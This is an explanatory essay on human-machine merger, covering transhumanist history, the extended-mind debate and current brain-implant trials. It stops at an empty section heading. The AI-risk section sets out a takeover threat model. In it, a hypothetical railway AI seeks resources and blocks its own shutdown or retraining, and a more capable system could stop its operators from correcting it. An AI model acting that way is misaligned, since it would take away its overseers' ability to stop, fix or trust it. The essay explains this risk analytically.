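# Human-machine merger: whether enhancement will join people and AI in one category, and what follows for AI risk

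## Where the idea of merging with machines comes from

Human-machine merger is the idea that people will join with computers, and with artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, so closely that the line between person and machine fades or disappears. Some people expect this to happen as technology improves. Others recommend it as a way for people to live safely beside machines that may outthink them.

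Investors now fund attempts to merge people with machines. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported the launch of Merge Labs, which Sam Altman, head of the AI developer OpenAI, founded with five others on $252 million of seed funding. On 7 October 2026 a smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, announced $13.5 million for a device that would use ultrasound to read the brain without surgery, as Constantin reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026). Both firms want to build a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both.

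For some of the founders, the attraction is only partly medical. Alex Blania, who started Merge Labs with Altman, told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Altman had gone further in a 2017 blog post, presenting a merge as humanity's best case for surviving superintelligent AI (Gülen, 2026). Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to become one.

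So far, only about a hundred people have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), and Core Memory notes that most of what Merge Labs would need does not yet exist in a form fit for a mainstream medical device. Existing implants help people with paralysis or similar conditions regain abilities. An implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor, for example, gives him back roughly what other people do with a hand. Enhancement would mean raising a capacity above what the person would otherwise have. Sumner Norman, another of Merge's founders, thinks restoration and enhancement lie on a continuum and that the devices which restore functions today will later create new ones, which may be right but is a forecast.

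### The first statements of the idea

People speculated about rebuilding humans before the electronic computer existed. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) cites two British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Haldane predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and Bernal wrote about bionic implants in 1929. Their shared outlook is now called transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits of mind, body and lifespan.

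Bostrom credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley and cites a book of 1957. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), who worked through Huxley's papers, traces his use of it back to a private note of 11 February 1951. In that note Huxley picked up "transhuman" from a play by T. S. Eliot and tried out "transhumanism" as a name for the religion of the future. He used the word publicly that April in a lecture in Washington. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used it in 1937, for an ideology that would bridge the various humanisms of his day, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall had used it in 1940. There is no firm evidence that Huxley took it from either.

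In *Transhumanism*, the 1957 essay that made the word widely known, Huxley put his hopes in education, a better social environment and the cultivation of the inner life, and did not mention joining people to machines. He reasoned that if people can learn tennis, they could learn mystical ecstasy too. His formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He did not say how much change "remaining man" allows, though he expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. He was firmer that the species should transcend itself as a whole, not just a few individuals. Transhumanists today, on Dunér's description, want to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form, which is harder to reconcile with "remaining man" than the methods Huxley proposed.

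Machines became part of the idea in 1960, at first for a purpose unrelated to intelligence. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space instead of sending the earth's conditions along with them. They compared a traveller in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water with it onto land. They coined "cyborg" for a body with added parts that regulate it automatically, without conscious control. The term now covers any organism with artificial parts integrated into its functioning.

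In their main example, a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure and a controller compares the reading with a value suited to conditions in space. The difference between the two drives a small implanted pump, which releases a drug to raise or lower the pressure. Researchers had already tried the pump in rats and rabbits, and available capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. The remaining work was to join known parts, provided that somebody could work out the right blood pressure for space.

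Clynes and Kline wanted to leave the astronaut's mind free. They wrote that an astronaut who must keep adjusting equipment to stay alive is a slave to the machine. The cyborg's devices would do the upkeep so that the person could explore and think. They made one uncomfortable exception, for psychotic episodes. An astronaut in such an episode might refuse medication, so they wanted a companion, or controllers on earth, to be able to trigger the injection from outside. Their proposal, which introduced the word "cyborg", therefore already raised the question of who controls a device inside someone else's body.

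The closest precursor to today's proposals had appeared six months earlier. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly", and that the pair would think as no brain had thought before. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist turned computer researcher, started from a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it gave him a definite idea of what could be gained. Computers would take over the clerical work and test models against data, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

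Licklider's prerequisites were computer time-sharing, better memory and memory organisation, programming languages, and input and output equipment, none of which required surgery. But he did describe people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", slow to exchange information with a fast machine. Ray Kurzweil, an AI scientist who has long predicted a merger, now makes the same complaint about the smartphone and hopes to move its functions into the brain, as International Business Times reported in *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

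People tend to forget that Licklider's paper did not present the partnership as permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". People would set the goals "at least in the early years". Before machines became dominant, he expected a "fairly long interim" that would be the most creative period in the history of thought. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

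Licklider valued the partnership between people and computers because they were good at different things. If machines become better at nearly all of those things, that reason no longer applies, and anyone who proposes merging as a permanent arrangement needs another reason to keep humans in the system.

### The risk that merging is meant to answer

The idea that machines might overtake people was already respectable by 1960. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could keep it subservient, for instance by cutting the power at the right moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

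The statistician I. J. Good turned the worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper that grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make.

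Good attached a condition to that last claim, which was that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history quotes the passage without this condition, which makes Good sound more carefree than he was. He was still an enthusiast, and his paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and although nobody did, his argument does not depend on the date.

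Good's machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Brundage (2015) gives almost the same definition in a review of Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*. No AI system meets this definition as of October 2026. The strongest current systems do skilled work in programming and mathematics, but people still choose most of the problems and check much of the output.

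A second term, alignment, means the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects or serves want. With these two terms the standard argument for worrying about AI takes four steps:

1. AI systems may become far more capable than people.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Capable systems with different goals have reason to gain resources and to resist correction.
4. People could then lose control for good.

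Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin their case for catastrophic risk with Good's reasoning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That reasoning is one route to the first step, but developers could also get there by ordinary, gradual improvement. A sceptic can accept that machines will help to design machines and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

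The second step concerns alignment. Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback and judge it by its behaviour, rather than writing out its goals line by line. A system can behave well under those tests and still pursue something that only resembles what its developers wanted, and the difference may show only in circumstances that nobody tested. Informed people probably disagree most about how likely this is and how large the difference would be.

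The third step does not require malice. Suppose a very capable system runs a railway and its only goal is punctual trains. More computing power, money and authority over staff would help it. It would expect the trains to run late if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. The same holds for a system with almost any other goal, because resources and continued operation are useful for nearly all of them. But a system with a reason to behave this way won't necessarily do so. One with a modest goal and a short deadline may gain too little to bother, and one that cares about obeying its operators has a reason not to.

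The words "for good" in the fourth step distinguish this risk from ordinary accidents. When a machine fails, people normally stop it, find the fault and try again. Turing's remark about cutting the power assumes that they can stop it. A system that is much more capable than its operators, and has a reason to stay on, might prevent them from stopping it, and they would then have no chance to fix the fault and try again. All four steps are claims about what may happen, so two people can accept all four and still assign very different probabilities to the conclusion.

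Merging is supposed to break this chain, most directly at the start. In Good's picture, the danger is that machines keep improving while human intelligence stays the same. If people could improve just as fast by joining themselves to machines, perhaps no gap would open. But Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be only an interim, and controlling a cursor is far from matching a superintelligence. It is therefore an open question whether a merger will happen, whether it would make AI less dangerous, and who would gain from it. Huxley wanted to raise the whole species, but the first devices may reach only some of its members.

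## What merging could mean, and what would count as a single category

People who predict or recommend a merger often leave unclear what would join with what. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, reports finding no public explanation of how people would merge with AI, and suspects that most proposals amount to exchanging information with a computer faster than a keyboard allows. The fullest account niplav found is a 2017 essay by the writer Tim Urban about Musk's ideas. In Urban's account, an AI system would become an extra layer of the mind, alongside the cortex and the limbic system, which handles much of emotion and appetite. The person would feel that they had worked out the AI's answers themselves.

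That account covers how a merger might feel, but not how the machine and the brain would divide the work. niplav also objects that an AI system might be a cleverer optimiser than the cortex and have its own goals, which is not true of the limbic system. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, likewise find Musk's reasons for radical augmentation clearer than his account of how it would happen.

### Four relations between a person and a machine

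Suppose a translator looks up a word in an online dictionary and then closes the page. This is *use*, in which the machine helps with a task she could also do with another tool or, more slowly, with none.

Now suppose that she works for years with a system that drafts sentences as she types, learns from her corrections and keeps a record of her choices. She plans her sentences around what she expects it to suggest, and works badly without it. This is *coupling*, a lasting two-way link between a person and a device. The person's thinking relies on the link, but their brain stays intact. A BCI might make the link faster, but a keyboard can be enough.

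*Incorporation* means that a device does part of the work of the brain or body from within. If the translator went deaf and received a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, the implant would do some of her inner ear's work. A future device might do the same for a damaged language area of her brain.

In *replacement*, a nonbiological system takes over all of her mental functions. This could happen gradually, device by device, until no working brain tissue remains, or at once through uploading, which copies the brain's functional organisation into a computer. Whether the translator would survive is a separate question from whether the resulting system would work.

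Coupling, incorporation and replacement all count as merger, but use does not. These three are so different that "people will merge with AI" has no definite meaning until the speaker picks one. Coupling may already be happening, whereas nobody knows how to carry out a replacement.

The border between use and coupling is blurred, because reliance comes in degrees. One rough test is to take the device away and see how much worse the person does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, was 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors seem to have come to rely on the tool, but the evidence is thin,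 because the study covered only nineteen endoscopists and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, also give some reason for doubt, since they found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving.

### Enhancing a brain and adding to it

Biological enhancement is none of these four relations, because it changes people without joining them to machines. If a genetic change gave a whole population better memory, its relation to its computers would stay the same. Transhumanists have hopes for both genetics and implants. Either might lead to posthumans, human descendants whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, but only implants would bring people and machines closer together.

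It also matters whether a method improves the brain itself or gives an unchanged brain something more to work with. Erler and Müller use the example of a calculator, which gives us the right answer to a long multiplication without improving our own arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" as a wider term that also covers tools such as an AI adviser.

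An addition to the brain could be living tissue rather than a machine, which would leave the person entirely biological. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares BCIs with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells and that surgeons might one day connect to a person's brain. Kitamura prefers adding either one to replacing parts of the brain, because replacements must fit inside the skull, which limits how much they can improve the brain.

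In Kitamura's model, the unaided brain has a processing capacity of Φ_H. An organoid raises the total to Φ_H + ΔΦ and a machine raises it to Φ_H + ΔΦ′, and engineers could in principle increase either addition indefinitely. The two differ in their effect on what Kitamura calls the authenticity of consent, roughly whether a decision remains the person's own. The model assumes that the brain must do the processing on which valid consent depends. The brain must also handle the information that passes between it and the machine, so this flow, I_flow, cannot exceed Φ_H. Only the brain therefore limits the capacity for authentic decisions, however powerful the machine becomes. An organoid raises this limit because Kitamura counts its tissue as brain.

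A bottleneck of this sort is plausible, since people can follow only so much of what a fast machine does. But the result depends on Kitamura's boundary, which counts grown tissue as part of the person and the machine as outside. Anyone who thinks a machine can be part of a person's mind has no reason to accept that boundary.

### The argument that minds extend beyond the head

*The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), gives the best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the body. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so some of their thinking happens on the screen.

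Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work clearly seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button and screen do the same job, and the obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. The general idea, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if we would count a process as part of thinking if it happened in the head, we should count it as such wherever it happens.

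Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to the museum too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour just as her memory explains hers. They also describe a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he has a different belief from Otto, although nothing in his head is different.

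Most notebooks would not qualify. In Otto's case, Clark and Chalmers pick out four features:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether past acceptance is necessary, because people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them, but they think the other conditions are crucial.

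Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook can be part of his mind even though its connection to the rest of his mind is much slower than that of Inga's memory. They give the example of Lucy, whose memory is biological but poorly linked to the rest of her mind. She still believes what she can readily recall, even if recalling it takes her longer. Kurzweil hopes to move the smartphone's functions into the brain. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the information on his phone might already belong to his mind, in which case an implant would only make the connection faster.

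### The objection from coupling

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call it a "coupling-constitution fallacy" to infer that a notebook is part of a mind because the two are closely connected. Their paper opens with a joke in which Clark explains that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things can interact closely without one being part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle.

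In their view, the nature of the process itself is what matters. They propose that thinking involves non-derived content, that is, states whose meaning does not come from a social convention. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook refers to museums because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a museum needs no such agreement. They also maintain that brains and tools process information on different principles. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive. They also accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, as Piredda (2017), who defends the other side, notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

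Clark (2006) replied that Adams and Aizawa seemed to want to refute the friends of the extended mind, "or perhaps merely to terminally embarrass" them. The charge of fallacy seems too quick. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because its entries do the job of beliefs, not merely because he always has it with him. Adams and Aizawa suggest that a rock would qualify too if someone always carried it and trusted it, but a rock contains no information, such as a museum's address, that could do that job. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They think the charge still raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its states mean, and Otto and his notebook may or may not meet that condition.

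This leaves a disagreement about whether something belongs to a mind because of the job it does or because of how it does it. Adams and Aizawa wrote that the brain can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while consumer devices, including mobile phones and personal computers, cannot. Phones now do both, so some of their evidence is out of date. They could reply that phones do these things differently from brains, which may well be true, but then they need to explain why that difference matters more than the similarity in what gets done.

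One can take coupling seriously without taking a side in this dispute. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended mind with embedded cognition, the view that tools can support thinking while remaining part of a person's surroundings. Embedded and extended-mind theorists would expect Otto to behave the same way, so it is hard to see what experiment on his performance could decide between them. Both can agree that he and his notebook are coupled, because coupling requires only that his thinking relies on it.

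### Whether a chatbot meets the conditions

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail their conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many more people now fit that description. According to Margondai and colleagues, Clark, Smart and Clowes argued in 2025 that the extended mind thesis has converged with the way engineers build and people use retrieval-augmented language models. Such a model looks up text in an outside store before it answers, much as Otto consults his notebook. This comparison puts the chatbot in Otto's position. It would take a separate argument to show that a chatbot extends its user's mind, because the chatbot would then have to be in the notebook's position.

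A chatbot on a phone is nearly always available, but Otto also rarely acts without consulting his notebook. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 31 per cent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, which is much less often than before most decisions. Some heavy users probably do meet the condition of constant availability and use.

A chatbot is easy to access, since it answers in seconds, but what the user has access to is less obvious. Otto's notebook contains the address before he looks, whereas a chatbot often composes its answer when asked and may give a different one the next day. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless developers add an external memory. A chatbot that stores the user's own notes and plans is more like the notebook, and those notes are the best candidate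 for part of the user's mind.

Automatic trust is the most troublesome condition. Margondai and colleagues report that language models tend to state 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they are right, so a sensible user checks their answers. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". A careless user who believes whatever the chatbot produces therefore comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one, because the condition concerns how people treat information, not how they should. *Irresponsible Counselors* adds that people often lean on automated advice when a situation is unclear, even if they know the system to be fallible. Quite a few users may therefore meet the condition when it would be better for them not to.

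Anything the chatbot has just generated fails the condition of past acceptance, though notes that the user saved may meet it. Some philosophers respond by looking for a looser category. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) proposed the term "AI extenders" for systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust, and Margondai and colleagues prefer this description. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo suggest "midtended" for hybrid human-AI work that lies between creation a person directs from within and thinking that extends outside the body.

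Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go much further. They expect AI to move from tool to social agent to part of the self, and they draw on the biologist Michael Levin's view that the boundary of a self can expand. They would measure the joining by how much information the person's and the AI's decisions share over repeated interactions. This would detect influence, but a patient who always follows a doctor's advice would also score highly, and few people would call the doctor part of the patient. The measure could therefore establish coupling, but Adams and Aizawa's objection would still apply. Gutoreva and colleagues also warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflection. This is close to the automatic trust that Clark and Chalmers require, so designers who prevented it might also prevent the AI from meeting their 1998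 conditions for being part of the self.

Most people thus use chatbots, and some heavy users are probably coupled to them. Even if a chatbot became part of a user's mind, the result would be a larger person. Clark holds that extended thinking remains "organism centered". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him on this, then raises the reverse possibility of a machine whose thinking extends into people. The company that runs the chatbot could also still run the same model for other customers, or with no user at all.

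### Five criteria for sharing a category

Whether two beings belong in one category depends on the criterion. They can be compared by material (what they consist of), functional organisation (how their parts work together to produce thought and behaviour), descent (how they came to exist, and from whom), goals, and moral and legal standing (how others ought to treat them and how the law does treat them). The table applies these criteria to some hard cases.

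| Case | Material | Functional organisation | Descent | Goals | Moral and legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant user (incorporation) | Biological, with a small device | Human; the device does part of the ear's work | Human parents | The person's own | A person |
| Paralysed person with an implanted BCI (incorporation) | Biological, with a small device | Human; the device carries some commands in place of nerves or muscles | Human parents | The person's own | A person |
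| Heavy chatbot user (use or coupling) | Biological | Human; some thinking relies on an outside system | Human parents | The person's own, though the chatbot may influence them | A person; the chatbot is a product |
| Gene-edited adult (no relation to a machine) | Biological | Human, perhaps with some greater capacities | Human parents, with an edited genome | The person's own | A person |
| Upload (replacement) | Computer hardware | Human, if the copy is accurate | A copy of one person's brain | At first those of the original | Unsettled; none exists |
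| AI trained on one person's writing (no merger) | Computer hardware | That of an AI model | Developers built it from a person's text | May imitate the person's; what it pursues depends on training | A product |

The BCI user shows that a single case can fit more than one label. The implant takes over some functions of a damaged body, which is incorporation, but the computer it controls can remain an ordinary tool. Erler and Müller call such a device a "therapeutic enhancement". It restores the patient's ability to use a computer by letting them control it by thought alone, which other people cannot do.

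None of this makes the patient hard to classify as a person, and the same is true of the cochlear implant user, the chatbot user and the gene-edited adult. They all resemble other people on every criterion that seems to matter. If enhancement produced only people like these, we could describe them as humans with unusual features, and AI systems would be as separate from them as from the rest of us.

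The upload shares its material with AI systems and its organisation with people. Those who think minds depend on organisation will probably group it with humans, unlike those who think biology is essential. The AI trained on one person's writing learned to match what the person wrote, whereas an upload would copy the process that produced the writing. The two may still look similar from outside, since the AI could write letters that the person's friends would accept as genuine. niplav places both on a spectrum that runs from biological humans through BCI users and uploads to systems that imitate humans, and would trust an imitation much less than an upload in circumstances unlike any in its training.

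Shared goals are probably the most important criterion for somebody worried about AI, and they do not depend on the other criteria. Two people can share material, organisation and descent and still want each other dead, while an AI system could share none of these with its user and still pursue what the user wants.

### Three claims about the future

Predictions of a merger often run together three claims:

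1. Some hybrids will exist, meaning people who have machine parts or are coupled to machines.
2. Nearly all people will become hybrids.
3. No machines without a human part will remain.

Some human-machine hybrids already exist, including people with cochlear implants and trial participants with implanted BCIs. But the existence of hybrids doesn't abolish the two groups they combine, just as horses and donkeys are still different animals after thousands of years of mules.

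Even if nearly everyone becomes a hybrid, data centres could still run AI systems that have no human part. There would then still be two categories, hybrids and machines. People might be much more capable than before, and this could matter a great deal, but it would not put them in the same category as those systems.

If every machine had a human part but many people refused implants and avoided relying on AI, there would still be two categories, unmodified people and hybrids. A single category requires both that nearly all people become hybrids and that no purely artificial systems remain. The spread of implants cannot bring about the second condition, which advocates of merging tend to leave unstated.

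Even if both claims hold, the category might not mean much if all it requires is a human part and an artificial part. niplav describes arrangements in which a person with a BCI rates the outcomes that an AI system proposes, or does the long-term planning for a system that handles everything else. A data centre that keeps one such person on hand would then be in the same category as a person with a cochlear implant, though the two have very little in common on any of the five criteria.

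The claim that no purely artificial systems will remain is also the most fragile, because a single exception would make it false. niplav gives a reason to expect exceptions. In a human-machine pair, whichever is worse at most parts of a task limits what the pair can do. Once that is the person, systems without a person could outcompete those that include one. Licklider expected something similar at the end of his interim. AI systems without a human part are also already running, so the claim can come true only if people shut them all down or build a human part into every one.

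## What brain implants can do today

An implant that merged people with AI would have to carry more information between brain and computer than eyes, ears, hands and voices already do. Today's implants have the more modest purpose of helping people control a computer or produce words when they cannot move or speak. In small trials, a few of these people have learned to move a cursor about as quickly as a healthy person using a mouse. Implants that provide useful artificial sight or speed up thinking are still only planned.

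### Reading from the brain

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse. An electrode very close to the neuron can pick up this pulse, but an electrode on the scalp detects only the blurred sum of signals from huge numbers of neurons. Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a hair, according to Fortune (2024). A surgical robot places the threads in a part of the brain that controls movement.

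After a spinal injury, commands from this region no longer reach the muscles. But the person can still try to move, and trying still changes which neurons fire. A BCI uses this in four steps:

1. The participant attempts movements that researchers specify, such as pushing a hand to the left, while the electrodes record.
2. The researchers train a program, the decoder, to match patterns of firing to the attempted movements.
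3. The participant then attempts movements freely, and the decoder turns the firing into commands for a cursor.
4. The participant watches the cursor and corrects it, much as anyone does with a mouse.

According to the company's own account, summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, participants stop thinking about their hand after a few minutes of practice, and the cursor moves where they want it to.

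The same method can produce text. A trial at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had two participants, one with a spinal cord injury and one with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They saw an ordinary keyboard on which each letter corresponded to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). They attempted the movements, the decoder turned these into letters, and a language model corrected the result. Calibrating the device took as few as 30 sentences. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Earlier systems often made people steer a cursor from letter to letter, which the lead researcher, Justin Jude, calls far slower in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

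For speech, surgeons put the electrodes in brain areas that are active when a person tries to talk. The decoder matches the neurons' firing to phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and software assembles them into words. One such device reached 62 words a minute in 2023, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people take in and produce information. Vocabularies have grown from 50 words to any word in the dictionary, according to the speech-BCI researcher Stavisky in techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet*.

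Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, gave its first public demonstration in March 2026. Kenneth Shock, who had lost his speech to ALS and received his implant that January, spoke through a computer that reproduced his voice from before the illness (Wyde, 2026). The result is impressive, but one man's demonstration can't show how often the decoder gets unrehearsed sentences wrong. Comparing it with the typing trial would require his speed and error rate.

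### Writing to the brain

An implant writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. This is much coarser than reading. A decoder can often separate the signals of several neurons recorded by one electrode, but when an electrode stimulates several neurons, they all fire, even those unrelated to the intended sensation. Researchers also don't know which pattern of firing would produce the sight of a particular face.

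Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, shows how hard it is to send detailed images to the brain. A processor converts images from a camera in a pair of glasses into patterns of stimulation, which the implant delivers directly to the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes. Its stimulation chip has 1,680 channels, according to Neurotech Reports, whereas the optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. Some scientists warn that even 45,000 electrodes would give only blurred vision, according to Finance.ua's *Neuralink готовит имплант Blindsight для восстановления зрения*. Musk has compared the first images to Atari graphics.

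In June 2025 Neuralink presented results from monkeys implanted with Blindsight, its device for restoring sight. When the implant stimulated the visual cortex, the monkeys' eyes moved as if they had seen something. Musk had said in March 2025 that a person would receive Blindsight by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. As of November 2026 the company had not reported implanting it in a human, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Musk wrote that the first implant was coming "soon". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has designated Blindsight a "breakthrough device", which speeds up review but does not approve the implant for use in people.

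Earlier attempts to restore sight with implants give some reason for caution. In some forms of blindness, the retina's light-sensing cells die but the cells that send its signals to the brain survive. Several companies put electrode arrays in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work every patient remained legally blind, and that the main companies went out of business and left their patients with abandoned hardware. Blindsight stimulates a different place, so it won't necessarily fail for the same reasons, but its makers have yet to show that more channels produce useful sight.

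Some enthusiasts hope to write whole skills into the brain. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why this would be harder than copying a file. A pianist's skill depends on the particular hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correction that she practised with. Activity copied from her cortex into someone else's would have to fit that person's hands and muscles too. Jiang allows that stimulation might speed up learning, and leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

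### The trials so far

Neuralink announced on 28 January 2026 that it had 21 participants, up from 12 in September 2025. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) put the number at 26 in June, but its source was a post on X. In July 2024 Musk had forecast about a thousand by 2026. The trials run in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no health authority has approved the device for sale. In November 2026 Neuralink said that the FDA had agreed to a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to support its application for approval, according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026).

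The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed in all four limbs and received his implant in January 2024. A few weeks later, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, which slowed his cursor until engineers rewrote the decoding software. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, he set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second on the 133rd day after surgery, with only about 15 per cent of the electrodes working. His case is evidence that at least the first version of the implant was not durable, but it also shows that good cursor control may need far fewer than a thousand electrodes.

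Neuralink says that after it made changes in response, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says it has recorded no serious adverse events linked to the device, presumably not counting the retraction. These are the company's own figures on a small group. No participant has had the implant for three years, so the figures don't cover how it performs after ten or twenty, which matters to anyone hoping to depend on such a device for life.

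Participants still seem to benefit. One, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and another has fed himself with a robotic arm. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant steering an electric wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats the video as a sign of feasibility but says fuller evidence on safety and reliability is still needed.

Other companies make different trade-offs between signal quality and surgery. Synchron places its electrodes inside a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but keeps them further from the neurons. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain. Paradromics puts electrodes into the tissue, as Neuralink does. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's device on a benchmark the company designed. That figure is the rate at which the device can transfer information,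 and a person may not be able to make choices at anything like that rate.

### Merge Labs and the plan to do without electrodes

Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes into the brain. It plans to use molecules to connect with neurons, and ultrasound to carry information in and out. Ultrasound passes through tissue but cannot directly detect a neuron's electrical pulse, so the molecules would have to turn the neuron's activity into something ultrasound can detect. To send information in, they would have to turn ultrasound into something that affects the neuron. If this worked, one device might reach many more neurons than a set of electrode threads can, without damaging tissue on the way in.

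OpenAI made the largest investment in Merge Labs' seed round of January 2026, which valued the company at $850 million (Gülen, 2026, *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*). Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell also invested (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*). In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI explains its interest by saying that BCIs will give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI, which would make the market much larger than people with paralysis.

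*Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) summarises the company's launch announcement, which promises high bandwidth, integration with advanced AI, and eventually a device safe and accessible enough for broad use. So far these are only goals. People already use Neuralink's implant every day, whereas Merge Labs has yet to show that its method can read a person's intentions.

### How fast the connection is

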